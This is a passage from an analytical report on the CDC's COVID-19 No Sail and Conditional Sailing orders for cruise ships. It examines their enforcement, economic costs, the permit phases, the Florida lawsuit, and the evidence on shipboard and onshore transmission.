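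Norwegian resisted for longer. After a notice on 22 May, it replied that it allowed up to four people at a dining table, needed self-service buffets because it was short of staff, and was "encouraging" crew to wear masks. The CDC wrote again on 2 July. A week later Norwegian reported that it had made masks compulsory, ended self-service and set up "mask patrols" of security staff who could send people back to their cabins. Disney received a notice in June about its buffet and about placing sick and healthy crew too close together. It denied having an active buffet, saying that crew pointed at the food and colleagues served it.

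The CDC's account of each case ends with the company's explanation or a promise to do better, rather than a fine or prosecution. The letters still had some effect, as Norwegian's second answer shows. The CDC also had leverage because it could refuse to let companies use a port or send crew home on ordinary flights. But it relied heavily on companies' own reports, and Royal Caribbean's first answers show how unreliable those could be. The CDC's later checks aboard 11 ships were more reassuring, but most of the fleet had left by then.

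Companies could also avoid the process by leaving US waters. Windstar and Virgin Voyages, like Carnival, submitted response plans and then withdrew their ships. Misrahi writes that a few operators withdrew rather than complete the review. These departures were lawful and served one of the order's main aims, because a ship that stayed away could not send patients to American hospitals. But they left the CDC with little power to protect any crew still aboard.

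### The cost to ports, workers and companies

The Federal Maritime Commission opened an investigation of the shutdown in April 2020, led by Commissioner Louis Sola. His September report on Florida estimated that the state had lost $3.2 billion in economic activity and 49,500 jobs paying about $2.3 billion in wages, according to MercoPress' *US Federal Maritime Commissioner report on the staggering losses* (2020). The Florida Governor's Office (2021) described these as losses over the first six months. The lost jobs were roughly a third of the 149,000 or so that the industry had supported in Florida. Sola relied partly on interviews with port directors and business leaders who wanted cruises to restart, and he openly argued for a restart himself.

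Public ports were especially exposed. PortMiami expected to lose $55 million in 2020. Port Canaveral, which earned 70% of its revenue from cruises, halted all new capital projects it had not already funded, its chief executive said in Central Florida Public Media's *Canaveral Port Authority CEO Responds to No-Sail Order Extension* (2020). The port of Galveston, Texas, had earned 47% of its revenue from cruises the year before, nearly all of it from two companies. In Key West, cruises accounted for 15% of the city's tax revenue, but some residents were campaigning to restrict or remove the ships.

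CLIA, a trade group that was pressing to reopen the industry, estimated that the suspension cost the country more than $25 billion in economic activity and eliminated 164,000 jobs between mid-March and early November (CLIA, 2020). It also said that nearly 1,000 jobs were lost for each day without cruises, but its total works out to about 700 a day.

The three largest companies lost about $20 billion in their 2020 financial years: $10.2 billion at Carnival, $5.8 billion at Royal Caribbean and $4 billion at Norwegian. These losses cover operations around the world, many of which the CDC had no power over. The companies survived by borrowing heavily and selling shares. In April 2020 Carnival raised $4 billion in secured debt at 11.5% interest.

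The industry later recovered, at least in sales. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) puts the industry's contribution to the US economy in 2024 at $75 billion, compared with the $53 billion a year that CLIA gave in 2020. It counts 333,000 jobs, fewer than CLIA's earlier 421,000, though the two counts may use different methods.

### How much of the cost came from the order

None of these estimates isolates the effect of the order. They compare a year of idle ships with a normal year, but 2020 would not have been a normal year for cruises under any policy. The largest estimate comes from *Economic Impacts of COVID-19 on Florida Ports and the State's Economy* (2020), prepared by consultants for the Florida Ports Council, which projected that Florida would lose $22 billion and 169,000 jobs through 2020. That is more jobs than cruises had supported in the state, because the study measured the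 effect of the whole pandemic on cargo as well as cruises. The Federal Maritime Commission's *Fact Finding 30 Interim Report Highlights Economic Impacts to Florida* attributes part of the fall in cargo to consumers buying less.

Alaska's losses are also hard to attribute to the CDC. The Federal Maritime Commission's *Commissioner Sola Issues Report Examining Economic Impacts of Cancelled Cruise Season* suggests that Alaska may have lost more per person than any other state, but Canada's port closure would probably have caused much of that loss even without the CDC's order.

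The order's cost is the income from cruises that companies would have run without it. That amount was probably small for the first month. It was probably largest for trips from Florida and Texas to the Caribbean in late summer and autumn, when the same companies were sailing in Europe. Even those ships would have carried fewer passengers than usual, since operators abroad had cut capacity. Sailing might also have lost the companies money, if new outbreaks had frightened customers away or led to more lawsuits and medical bills. A claim that the No Sail Order cost Florida $3.2 billion therefore blames the CDC alone for a loss that the virus, foreign governments and the companies' own decisions also helped cause.

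### Relief for some, but no compensation

The No Sail Order provided no compensation for operators, ports or crew. The CARES Act, the main federal rescue law of March 2020, limited its loans for large businesses to companies organized in the United States with most of their employees there. The three biggest cruise groups are run from Miami, but Carnival is incorporated in Panama, Royal Caribbean in Liberia and Norwegian in Bermuda, and most of their workers are foreign. They did not qualify, so they turned to private lenders and shareholders.

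Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, complained that federal relief packages had helped airports and transit agencies but not seaports. In March 2021 he proposed giving the state's ports $258.2 million from Florida's share of a later federal relief law, Seatrade Cruise News reported. Florida paid former cruise workers about $20 million in state unemployment benefits between the start of the pandemic and its lawsuit, compared with less than $500,000 in a typical year.

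The Federal Maritime Commission could offer only regulatory help. Its rules require cruise operators to post security equal to 110% of the largest amount they have held in fares for future trips, which ties up money that a small company may need to survive. The Commission's *Fact Finding 30 Phase 1 Report Identifies Proposal* describes a change aimed mostly at small American operators, nearly all of whose ships fly the US flag. According to the Commission's *Fact Finding 30 Final Report Released*, smaller lines and all lines serving Alaska eventually received some regulatory relief.

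## The Conditional Sailing Order: reopening by permit

The CDC's *Framework for Conditional Sailing and Initial Phase COVID-19 Testing Requirements* (2020), known as the Conditional Sailing Order, replaced the No Sail Order on 30 October 2020. It kept the ban on passenger cruises in US waters but let companies carry passengers on any ship that had a certificate. Like the earlier order, it covered ships with capacity for 250 or more people. It would expire on 1 November 2021 at the latest.

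A ship that met the CDC's conditions could now sail while others stayed idle, instead of waiting for a deadline. But the CDC could refuse, suspend or revoke a certificate because of problems on one ship, or for public health reasons "affecting cruise travel as a whole." The second ground let it, in effect, bring back the shutdown. A company could appeal only to the CDC director, and only over matters particular to that company.

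### Why the CDC chose permits

The CDC compared the permit system with two alternatives. It rejected unrestricted sailing for the same reasons it had stopped the ships: the virus could persist among the crew, and passengers could carry it ashore. It rejected a further No Sail Order because a blanket ban applied equally to careful and careless companies, whereas permits would let the careful ones return sooner.

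These alternatives were the two extremes, and the CDC discussed nothing in between, such as recommending standards and letting companies sail, which is roughly what it did from January 2022. It also estimated neither the benefits of permits nor the costs of keeping ships idle, but concluded that the benefits were greater.

The CDC also made an economic argument. Markets can fail when sellers know much more than buyers, and the CDC argued that passengers could not judge how well a ship's health measures would protect them, especially when infected people often had no symptoms. It said minimum standards would correct this failure. The argument is sound, but it supports giving passengers better information at least as well as it supports banning uncertified ships, and the CDC was already publishing a color code for each ship. A stronger economic case for compulsory rules is that infected passengers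 could harm people ashore who had never bought a ticket. The CDC relied on that harm when it rejected unrestricted sailing, but did not describe it as a market failure.

Part of the order's design came from the industry's own advisers. In the summer of 2020, Royal Caribbean and Norwegian set up the Healthy Sail Panel, a group of experts led by Michael Leavitt, a former health secretary, and Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration. The CDC sent two observers. According to Misrahi, the agency adopted the panel's ideas of reopening in phases and running simulated voyages, which were trial cruises with volunteers. But CDC staff thought the panel's recommendations did too little to keep infected people from boarding.

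### The four phases

The order set out four phases:

1. **Crew testing.** Within 60 days, companies had to have a laboratory on shore test everyone in the crew, and had to equip each ship to run its own rapid tests. After that, the crew would normally take a test every week. New crew arriving from land had to spend 14 days in quarantine.
2. **Simulated voyages.** A company first needed written agreements with the port and local health authorities wherever the ship would dock. These had to cover hospital care, housing on shore for infected and exposed people, and a limit on the number of ships using the port. It could then ask to run a trial.
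3. **Certification.** After a successful trial, the company applied for a conditional sailing certificate. The chief executive, the chief compliance officer and the most senior medical officer all had to sign statements that the ship met the CDC's standards, and a false statement could be a crime.
4. **Restricted voyages.** Cruises could last no more than seven days. Everyone aboard had to take a test on the first and last days, and if infections reached a level set by the CDC, the ship had to return to port and cancel its next cruises.

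The testing equipment for the first phase was about the size of a desktop printer, according to a court statement by the head of the CDC's maritime unit, *Third Declaration of Captain Aimee Trefiletti* (Treffiletti, 2021). The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida nevertheless described the equipment requirement as a duty to "build a laboratory" on each ship.

Under the order's timetable, a ship would need at least three months to get from requesting a trial to carrying paying passengers. Companies were supposed to request the trial 30 days in advance and, after completing it, apply for a certificate 60 days before the first paid cruise. The order also left many details to "technical instructions" that the CDC had not yet written, so a company could finish crew testing and have no way to begin the next phase.

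CLIA initially welcomed the order. Its president, Kelly Craighead, was "optimistic" that it was an important step toward sailing again, according to The Maritime Executive's *CDC Issues Framework for Resuming Cruise Ship Passenger Operations* (2020). The article also reported that the order gave no date for the first cruises.

### Five months without the next instructions

Most companies were due to finish testing their crews by 29 December 2020. The CDC published instructions for the port, medical and housing agreements on 2 April 2021, about three months after that deadline and five months after the order. (Misrahi's article misprints the year as 2022, but the timeline on the CDC (2021) website confirms the date.)

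Misrahi summarizes the CDC's reasons for the delay. Companies needed more time to test their crews and buy scarce equipment. CDC staff had to brief the new officials who arrived with the change of president on 20 January. The instructions also took time to write, because the CDC had to consult other federal agencies and local authorities.

The shortages were real. HHS's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2021), the health department's reply to Florida's lawsuit, reports that by 26 April companies had tested the crews of 56 of the 59 ships in US waters, but only 47 ships had completed the first phase. Shortages explain why companies were late, but they don't explain why the CDC had nothing ready for those that had finished. Companies could have negotiated with ports and hospitals while they waited for equipment. The other two reasons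 are more convincing, but they concern the government's workload, and under a permit system the companies had to stay idle until the government caught up.

By March the industry had lost patience. Royal Caribbean's chief executive, Richard Fain, called the order "unworkable," according to Cruise Industry News' *Pressure on CDC To Drop Conditional Sail Order Mounting* (2021). The industry pointed out that nearly 400,000 passengers had sailed in Europe, Asia and the South Pacific over the previous eight months, and that Americans were getting vaccinated quickly. The CDC had written the order before any vaccine was available, and the Food and Drug Administration had since authorized two in December.

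The April instructions disappointed the companies further. They required a plan for vaccinating crew and port workers, but a vaccinated ship still had to go through the same phases as any other. Cruise Trade News reported that the CDC had just announced that fully vaccinated people could travel within the country without a test or quarantine. Industry sources told Seatrade Cruise that officials had already told them much of the content verbally and that companies had begun acting on it.

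On 5 April CLIA called the instructions "unduly burdensome" and "largely unworkable." It accused the CDC of pursuing a "zero-risk objective" while the rest of the economy was only trying to reduce risk, according to Travel Agent Central's *CLIA Responds Negatively to CDC's 2nd Phase Technical Guidance*. This was an exaggeration, since the order's aim was to "mitigate" the spread of the virus and it allowed for some infections aboard. But CLIA was right that the CDC was treating cruises more strictly than other travel. The CDC argued that the virus spread more easily on ships, but that was a weaker reason for not giving vaccinated ships an easier route.

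Florida sued on 8 April. Five days later three Republican senators, Rick Scott and Marco Rubio of Florida and Dan Sullivan of Alaska, introduced the CRUISE Act, which would have revoked the Conditional Sailing Order and required the CDC to issue guidance instead. The announcement from Scott's office, *Sens. Rick Scott, Dan Sullivan, Marco Rubio Introduce CRUISE Act* (2021), called it the "No Sail Order," which had ended more than five months earlier. House members from the same two states backed companion legislation.

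On 21 April Scott and Sullivan tried to pass the bill quickly on the Senate floor, but Patty Murray, a Democrat from Washington State, blocked it by objecting, according to *Quick Passage of Sullivan/Scott CRUISE Act Blocked in Senate* (Office of Sen. Dan Sullivan, 2021). *Act To Overrule CDC's Cruise Restrictions Blocked in Senate* (Cruise Industry News, 2021) reported that the bill could have let cruises restart by 4 July. In May Congress passed the temporary waiver for Alaska cruises, but only for ships with a CDC certificate.

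### What changed in April and May 2021

From 12 April, senior officials from the CDC and other agencies met cruise companies twice a week. On 28 April, in a letter to the industry, the CDC (2021) acknowledged that cruising would "never be a zero-risk activity" and committed itself to passenger cruises by mid-summer. It also relaxed the process in several ways:

- The 30-day and 60-day periods became guidelines, and the CDC promised to answer each request within five business days.
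- One agreement could cover several ports, so a port with few hospital beds could rely on a neighbor.
- Hospitals no longer had to guarantee beds. A contract to take patients when there was space would do.
- When companies worked out how much quarantine housing they needed on shore, they could take into account passengers able to drive themselves home.
- Companies could bring back half of the extra crew they needed for the first paid cruise before the port agreements were final.

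The biggest change, listed near the end of the letter under "upcoming updates," let a ship skip the trial if 98% of its crew were fully vaccinated and the company had a plan to sail only when 95% of passengers were verified as fully vaccinated. The CDC later lowered the crew requirement to 95%. Misrahi explains that the percentages came from CDC modeling, which indicated that ships needed very high vaccination rates, along with testing and quarantine, to avoid large outbreaks.

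The letter came "after weeks of pushback from the cruise industry," according to Anchorage Daily News' *CDC outlines path for US cruises to resume by mid-July* (2021). Companies responded with relief, Fortune (2021) reported. The new option was awkward to use in Florida, though, because the CDC wanted cruise companies to verify vaccinations and the state penalized them for demanding proof. On 2 April Governor DeSantis had banned businesses from requiring proof of vaccination from customers, and he signed a similar ban into law on 3 May.

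On 5 May, six months after the order, the CDC (2021) published the instructions for trials and the application form for certificates, so companies now had everything they needed to complete the process. The CDC then revised its guidance again on 14, 18 and 26 May and 4 June. The State of Florida (2021) complained in a court filing that the agency was "moving the goalposts every day." Misrahi replies that the revisions reduced the burden on companies, and the examples support this. Even so, companies had to plan staffing and sell cabins under rules that changed four times in a month. The CDC's *Temporary Extension and Modification of Framework for Conditional Sailing Order (CSO)* (2021) extended the order to January 2022 and shows that by October the agency had also dropped the seven-day limit on cruises and the automatic return to port.

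### One ship's path: Freedom of the Seas

Royal Caribbean's Freedom of the Seas, based in Miami, was the first ship to complete the full process, including a trial. Before requesting the trial, the company had to certify that it had finished the crew testing phase and produce an agreement with the port and health authorities that named the ship.

The CDC's *Technical Instructions for Simulated Voyages by Cruise Ship Operators* (2021) set the rules for the trial. It had to last two to seven days, and the number of volunteers had to be at least a tenth of the number of passengers the ship would later be allowed to carry. Volunteers had to be adults who were either vaccinated or free of conditions that put them at high risk. The company had to tell them in writing that the health measures were "unproven and untested in the United States." The crew had to rehearse check-in, meals, shows, a medical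 evacuation and the transfer of infected people to isolation rooms, and practice isolating or quarantining at least 5% of passengers and nonessential crew. The CDC could end the trial if 1.5% of passengers or 1% of crew had COVID-19, and the company would then have to repeat it.

The ship left Miami on 20 June 2021 on a two-day cruise that stopped at CocoCay, the company's private island in the Bahamas. WGCU News (2021) reported a fully vaccinated crew and about 600 volunteer passengers. Travel Weekly's *Freedom of the Seas conducts a test cruise* put the number of volunteers at about 650, mostly company employees. With 650 passengers, ten infections among them would have been enough to end the trial.

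Five CDC inspectors examined the ship, and three of them stayed aboard for the voyage. Treffiletti's statement lists the faults they found. Staff had not learned to use the testing equipment properly, and some misused their protective gear. Unvaccinated passengers waiting for tests mixed with other passengers, and staff did not keep people with positive results away from those cleared to board. Staff also sometimes failed to identify the unvaccinated passengers who had to wear masks. Cruise.Blog's *First Ship Departs US Homeport After Fulfilling CDC Test Cruise Requirement* (2021) nevertheless reported that the ship "passed its test with flying colors." Treffiletti had reason to dwell on the faults, having written the statement to persuade a court that ships still needed CDC supervision. But the faults are specific, and several could have let an infected person board.

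The company then had to write an "after-action report" explaining how it would fix the problems. At least 75% of the volunteers also had to provide another sample three to five days after the trial, in this case by 27 June. The CDC issued the certificate on 28 June. On 2 July, ten days after the trial ended, the ship left for the Bahamas on a three-night cruise with vaccinated and unvaccinated passengers. Under the original 60-day guideline, it would have had to wait until late August.

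The trial was a good test of procedures, since it exposed mistakes that would not have shown up in a written plan, but it was a weaker test of how the virus would spread on an ordinary cruise. Ships could meet the minimum with a tenth of their permitted passengers, so dining rooms and corridors could be far emptier than usual. Employees are also probably more willing than customers to follow their company's rules. Companies could not count their voyages abroad toward the requirement, although these had carried real passengers for months.

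### The pace of approvals

Approvals came quickly once the instructions were complete. The table combines figures from Misrahi and Treffiletti.

| Date in 2021 | Ships with approved port agreements | Simulated voyages approved | Certificates approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | 22 | 9 | 2 (provisional) |
| 5 July | 47 | 13 | 12 |
| 21 October | 83 | 18 | 53 |

Some approved ships were not ready. Three of the 12 ships with certificates on 5 July still lacked confirmation that their crews had been tested or that the required illness reports had been sent in. Three other ships had postponed their trials in June because of infections among the crew, including one with 15 cases. Only four ships had begun paid cruises by 5 July, while 65 were operating under the order.

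The first was the Celebrity Edge, which left Port Everglades on 26 June 2021, after a gap of more than 15 months. The ship, part of the Royal Caribbean group, had skipped the trial because at least 95% of its passengers and crew were vaccinated. Four CDC inspectors watched the boarding and found some of the same confusion as in Miami, with unvaccinated passengers mixing with others before their test results were ready. They considered this less serious on a ship where nearly everyone was vaccinated.

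Most other ships also took the vaccination route. By 5 July the Freedom of the Seas was the only ship that had completed a simulated voyage, so the other 11 ships with certificates must have used vaccination. By 21 October the CDC had approved 53 certificates but only 18 simulated voyages, which suggests that at least 35 ships had skipped one. The simulated voyage had been central to the original order, but it had become the option for companies that wanted to carry more unvaccinated passengers, including families with young children.

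### The lawsuit or the vaccines?

The Florida Governor's Office's *CDC Obstructs, Backs Orders Discriminating Against Children and Breaks Florida Law* (2021) argued that the CDC "did almost nothing to re-open sailing until Florida filed suit." The timing partly supports this. The CDC had taken five months to produce one set of instructions. Within four weeks of the lawsuit, it had started twice-weekly meetings with companies, promised cruises by mid-summer, created the vaccination option and published all the remaining instructions. It released the last of these on 5 May, the same day the government filed its main brief against Florida's request for an injunction. In that brief, the government cited the instructions as evidence that the reopening was on schedule.

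But the CDC had published the April instructions six days before Florida sued, and according to Treffiletti it had held regular calls with the industry since November. Others were also pressing the CDC. CLIA had attacked the instructions three days before the lawsuit, and the senators introduced their bill five days after it. The cruise companies, which had the most to gain from a faster restart, had not joined the case. The injunction also came too late to explain the first sailings. The judge ruled for Florida on 18 June, but the injunction did not take effect until 23 July, by which time several ships were already sailing with CDC certificates.

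Vaccines better explain why the ships returned so quickly. Without them, the CDC would have had no good reason to waive the trials, and 11 of the first 12 ships would have needed a trial. The CDC would also have found it harder to relax the rules on hospital beds and quarantine housing, because its letter linked the need for both to each company's vaccination plans.

Pressure from the companies, Congress and Florida probably led the CDC to change its policy on vaccinated ships in late April, some weeks earlier than it otherwise would have. The evidence does not show how much of this was due to the lawsuit. Vaccines do not explain the change, because the CDC had known about them since December and still offered vaccinated ships no shortcut on 2 April. More Americans had been vaccinated by 28 April, but the case for treating those ships differently was much the same.

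## Evidence on whether the restrictions reduced disease

Vaccines and politics shaped the reopening, but the CDC justified both of its orders on health grounds. In July 2020 a CDC official warned that cruises could lead to "amplified" and "scattered" spread, according to Marco News' *Cruise ships pose risk for 'amplified,' 'scattered' COVID-19 community spread* (2020). The official was claiming both that the virus spreads more easily on ships than elsewhere and that passengers then carry it into their communities. When the CDC issued the Conditional Sailing Order, it also claimed that the order's conditions would make cruises safer.

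The virus spread unusually easily on ships, though the difference from other settings was probably smaller than the CDC suggested. There is much less evidence on whether the No Sail Order prevented infections ashore, or on how much the later conditions added to the effect of vaccines.

### Where the figure of 14.8 came from

When the CDC introduced the permit system, its main evidence that ships were riskier than other settings was an estimate of the basic reproduction number, or R0, from the Diamond Princess. R0 is the average number of people one infected person would infect in a group where nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. An outbreak can grow if R0 is above 1. R0 depends on the setting as well as the virus, so the same virus can have a higher R0 on a crowded ship than in a village.

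Rocklöv, Sjödin and Wilder-Smith (2020), in *COVID-19 outbreak on the Diamond Princess cruise ship*, estimated the ship's initial R0 at 14.8. They modelled the 3,700 people aboard in four groups: those who could still catch the virus, those incubating it, those who were infectious, and those who had recovered or left the ship. They started the model with one infectious passenger on 21 January and assumed five days of incubation followed by ten infectious days. They then adjusted the transmission rate until the model matched the reported cases, which had reached 619 by 19 February. The best fit was 1.48 new infections a day for each infectious person, or 14.8 over ten days.

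The outbreak on the Diamond Princess grew more slowly after Japan quarantined the ship. The researchers modelled this by cutting the contact rate by 70% from 3 February and shortening the infectious period to four days from 5 February, when the authorities began taking infected people to hospital. R0 then fell to about 1.8. Without these changes, the model produced 2,920 infections by 19 February instead of 613, so the researchers credited the measures with preventing 2,307 cases. *Backcalculating the Incidence of Infection with COVID-19 on the Diamond Princess* (Nishiura, 2020) estimated the likely dates of infection from 199 confirmed cases and also found that new infections fell sharply after 4 February.

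The CDC explained the R0 of 14.8 as meaning that each case aboard infected about 15 other people, but R0 describes only the start of an outbreak. At most 711 of the 712 known cases could have caught the virus from someone else in the group, so over the whole outbreak each case infected an average of less than one of the others.

The figure is also at the top of the published range. Kordsmeyer, Mojtahedzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Review on Outbreaks of SARS-CoV-2 on Cruise, Navy and Cargo Ships*, list other Diamond Princess estimates of 2.28 and about 11. *The Bayesian Susceptible-Exposed-Infected-Recovered model for the outbreak of COVID-19* gives 5.7, with a plausible range of 4.2 to 7.8.

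Much of the disagreement comes from assumptions. If people were infectious for five days instead of ten, an R0 of about 9 would produce the same early growth in the equations used by Rocklöv and colleagues. They also acknowledged that their estimate would be too high if more than one infected person had started the outbreak. That now looks less likely, because *Estimating epidemic dynamics with genomic and time series data* (2025) describes the outbreak as apparently coming from a single introduction.

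The CDC also repeated the study's comparison with Wuhan, where R0 was about 3.7, a quarter of the ship's figure. But the 3.7 was an average from other studies, which made their own assumptions. Rocklöv and colleagues suggested that the ship's R0 was four times higher than Wuhan's because its population density was four times higher. They calculated the ship's density by dividing the number of people aboard by the area of half its decks, but they calculated Wuhan's by dividing its population by its land area, which ignores the many floors of its buildings. So the match between the two ratios is probably a coincidence.

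The CDC's own researchers later used a much lower R0 than the 14.8 the agency had cited in the Conditional Sailing Order. In *Cruise ship travel in the era of COVID-19*, published six months after the order, Guagliardo, Prasad and colleagues (2021) chose an R0 of 5.0 because it reproduced the final share of people infected on the Diamond Princess, about 20%. An R0 of 5.0 is about a third higher than the Wuhan figure, so it still supports the claim that ships were risky, but much less strongly.

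### How typical was the Diamond Princess?

Even a precise number for the Diamond Princess would describe only one ship, which researchers studied because its outbreak was so large. Willebrand, Pischel and colleagues (2022), in *A review of COVID-19 transmission dynamics and clinical outcomes on cruise ships*, searched scientific papers and news reports from January to September 2020 and found known cases on 79 of the world's 354 ocean cruise ships. Those 79 ships had a median of three cases and a median attack rate (the share of people aboard with a known infection) of 0.2%, compared with 19% on the Diamond Princess.

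The low median is also misleading, because few ships tested everyone. On the six voyages where everyone was tested, the median attack rate was 37%. But five of those voyages carried only crew, and companies had more reason to test everyone once an outbreak was under way. The typical rate on an affected ship was probably between 0.2% and 37%, a range too wide to support much of a conclusion.

Guagliardo and colleagues looked at voyages that called at US ports or carried Americans between 19 January and 16 April 2020. They counted outbreaks on 89 voyages by 70 ships, with 1,669 laboratory-confirmed infections and 29 deaths. At least 232,920 people sailed on those voyages, so only 0.7% had a confirmed infection, but most never took a test. On the Grand Princess's Hawaii voyage, more than 56% of travelers declined one. Willebrand and colleagues report that passengers worried a positive result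 would mean a longer quarantine.

The study also supports two of the CDC's more specific concerns. Sixteen of the ships had outbreaks on more than one voyage, as one would expect if crews carried the virus from one cruise to the next. Each extra day at sea was associated with about 10% more cases.

The CDC counted 3,689 cases of illness and 41 deaths on ships between 1 March and 28 September 2020. Like the July total, this count includes illnesses that only resembled COVID-19, as well as the crew member who died within hours of boarding and must have caught the virus before he arrived. It also covers many months when ships had only crew aboard; the CDC added 716 cases and seven deaths after 10 July. The total therefore cannot show how dangerous a normal cruise was, but it shows that outbreaks continued after the passengers had left.

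### The comparison with airlines, hotels and casinos

Critics asked why the CDC kept cruise ships idle while airlines, hotels and casinos were open. The CDC answered that the virus spread faster on ships. In *CDC's role in helping cruise ship travelers*, the CDC (2020) explained that ships are more densely populated than most cities and that outbreaks had continued even on ships with far fewer people than usual.

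Guagliardo and colleagues compared attack rates in outbreaks that researchers had studied closely:

| Setting | Share infected |
|---|---|
| Flights | 0.3% to 18% |
| Schools | 13% |
| Grand Princess, Hawaii voyage | 14% of those tested |
| Households | 19% |
| Summer camps | 44% |
| Greg Mortimer, an expedition ship | 62% |

Ships were worse than most flights on this measure, but the 19% on the Diamond Princess matched the household rate and was less than half the rate at summer camps. The highest figure came from a ship with only 217 people aboard and a single dining room, which is further reason to doubt that the CDC's threshold of 250 separated dangerous ships from safe ones.

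The table partly reflects how long people spend together. A flight lasts hours and a cruise lasts days, so a cruise passenger can face a higher risk per trip than an airline passenger even if the virus spreads no faster per hour. The risk per trip matters most to someone deciding whether to travel, but a government trying to limit infections across the country also has to consider the number of travelers, and far more people fly than cruise.

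The comparison did not include hotels or casinos. The CDC had a better argument than R0 for treating ships differently from those businesses. Hotel and casino staff mostly go home at night, and an ambulance can reach a sick guest, whereas a ship at sea may need a Coast Guard helicopter. The CDC used similar reasoning in October 2021, when it dropped American-flagged ships from its order partly because they could quickly get patients to a hospital by ambulance.

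The critics' case was stronger in 2021 than in 2020. The 14.8 estimate dated from before anyone was vaccinated, and the judge in Florida's lawsuit found that the CDC had relied on outdated data.

### Did stopping the ships protect people ashore?

No study appears to have estimated how many infections or deaths the No Sail Order prevented, but there is good evidence that a single cruise could start a serious outbreak on land.

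The clearest case is the Ruby Princess's March 2020 cruise, which ended in Sydney. More than 100 passengers went to the ship's medical center with respiratory symptoms. But only 0.94% of those aboard had flu-like illness, just below the 1% at which New South Wales declared an outbreak, so officials rated the ship low-risk and let the passengers disembark. Willebrand and colleagues count 907 cases and 29 deaths among the people aboard, and report that by late April 13% of all Australian cases had links to the ship. *COVID-19: Integrating genomic and epidemiological data* matched virus genomes from cruise passengers to Tasmania's largest cluster, which included an outbreak in the state's north-west, where a hospital had admitted two of the passengers.

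The American evidence is less clear. *Genomic surveillance reveals multiple introductions of SARS-CoV-2 into Northern California* examined 11 virus genomes from the Grand Princess. All belonged to a lineage that had appeared in Washington State in January, before the ship's voyages. The ship could have spread that lineage further, but the genomes do not show how many infections on land came from its passengers.

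Cruise passengers were also a small part of international travel. *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19*, a CDC report, concluded that cruise passengers helped amplify the early epidemic. But it also reported that 1.74 million travelers arrived in February 2020 from Europe's Schengen countries, where the virus was spreading rapidly. Some infected cruise passengers had sailed only on ships the order could not cover. For example, the CDC later counted 149 infections among 589 US residents linked to tours on the Nile.

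Researchers cannot isolate the order's effect because it applied to every US port on the same day, leaving no similar ports or ships for comparison. Cruise companies also suspended their own operations and many foreign ports closed within days of the order, and ports in Japan, Thailand and Singapore had been turning ships away since February, according to *Where are the cruise ships?*. By the time the last passenger cruise docked in the United States, on 16 April, the virus was spreading widely on land and people were avoiding all kinds of travel.

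The order's timing also limited how much it could have achieved. Keeping infected travelers out matters most when a community has few cases. Guagliardo and colleagues note that travelers are not thought to contribute much to transmission once an epidemic is under way. Stopping cruises probably helped people ashore most in March 2020, when the companies had mostly stopped on their own. By late summer the order was keeping more ships in port, but each infected passenger would have made less difference to the epidemic.

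The same researchers' model gives a rough idea of how much disease cruises might have added in the summer of 2020. It simulated a seven-day cruise with 3,500 people, 30 of whom were infected when they boarded, a share that matched infection rates in Florida that June and July. Without precautions, the model produced 337 infections, 13 hospitalizations and three deaths. At that rate, 100 such ships sailing every week would have had about 34,000 infections a week, or about 7,000 with all the precautions in the model. For comparison, the whole country was reporting just over 300,000 cases a week in late September, though many infections went unreported.

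These totals are only a guide to scale, and the researchers warn against using their model for forecasts. The model leaves out the people whom passengers would have infected after going home, but some passengers would have caught the virus even if they had stayed ashore. The companies proposed to sail with precautions, so the lower total is closer to the choice the CDC faced.

Removing passengers was not enough to protect the crew who stayed on idle ships, and their infections count against any benefit ashore. Worldwide, 37 of the 104 voyages that Willebrand and colleagues studied had only crew aboard. On the Celebrity Flora, 48 of 69 crew members tested positive. The researchers counted slightly more cases among crew (1,792) than among passengers (1,658) between February and August 2020. These figures don't show that the CDC's order made crews worse off, because many of the ships were far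 from the United States and a restart would have exposed crews to new passengers.

### What precautions achieved in 2020

In Guagliardo and colleagues' model, each precaution helped on a seven-day cruise, but none was enough alone:

- Carrying 40% fewer passengers and 20% fewer service crew, with some social distancing, prevented 43% of infections.
- Testing everyone twice, with daily checks for symptoms, also prevented 43%.
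- Visiting one port instead of four prevented 21%.
- Combining all the measures prevented 80%, leaving 67 infections.

The model also supports the original seven-day limit on cruises. With every modeled precaution in place, the simulated total was 225 infections for one 14-day cruise and 134 for two seven-day cruises. The researchers left out masks because passengers take them off to eat, swim and sleep.

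A ship's risk also depended on conditions ashore. *Harnessing testing strategies and public health measures to avert COVID-19 outbreaks*, another modeling paper, estimated that a cruise without precautions would have 470 cases on average, with a plausible range of 19 to 1,300. The number depended strongly on how common the virus was where the passengers came from, so a company could follow the same rules all year and have very different results.

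The cruises that resumed abroad in 2020 provide evidence on how such precautions worked in practice. The Roald Amundsen had its outbreak in Norway even though it sailed at half capacity, had no self-service buffets and limited trips ashore. The company then admitted that it had broken its own rules, including those on quarantining foreign crew. The outbreak supports the CDC's later decision to make ships rehearse their procedures, but it is weak evidence that the procedures were inadequate.

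Most passengers on the Paul Gauguin in French Polynesia had to show a negative test before boarding, and the ship was less than half full. The CDC treated the ship's single case, three days into the voyage, as a warning about restarting, but the case could also be evidence that the precautions kept an infection from becoming an outbreak.

In March 2021, the industry cited nearly 400,000 passengers who had sailed during the pandemic. That total shows that companies could operate on a large scale, but neither it nor the CDC's list of outbreaks gives an infection rate.

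### Vaccinated voyages

American cruises resumed in June 2021, just before the Delta variant became dominant. CDC's *Temporary Extension and Modification of Framework for Conditional Sailing Order* (2021) reports 1,359 confirmed cases on ships following the order between 26 June and 21 October, along with 49 hospitalizations and 38 medical evacuations for COVID-19 or similar illness. The CDC did not give the number of passengers, so the infection rate cannot be calculated from these figures. The case count is also not directly comparable with the 1,669 infections of early 2020, because ships were testing far more people in 2021.

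Vaccination did not stop outbreaks. On one ship where everyone was vaccinated, 112 people tested positive over four consecutive voyages. One vaccinated passenger had tested negative three days before the cruise but boarded with symptoms, denied having them, and died three days later. The cruise line identified more than 30 close contacts of this passenger.

The CDC nevertheless judged the restart a success, because outbreaks had not overwhelmed ships' medical centers or strained hospitals ashore. It attributed the outcome aboard to high vaccination rates, which is plausible because vaccines were much better at preventing severe illness than infection. But vaccination was also the main way to qualify for a certificate, and the same ships were testing passengers and isolating the sick. The American figures cannot show how much each measure contributed.

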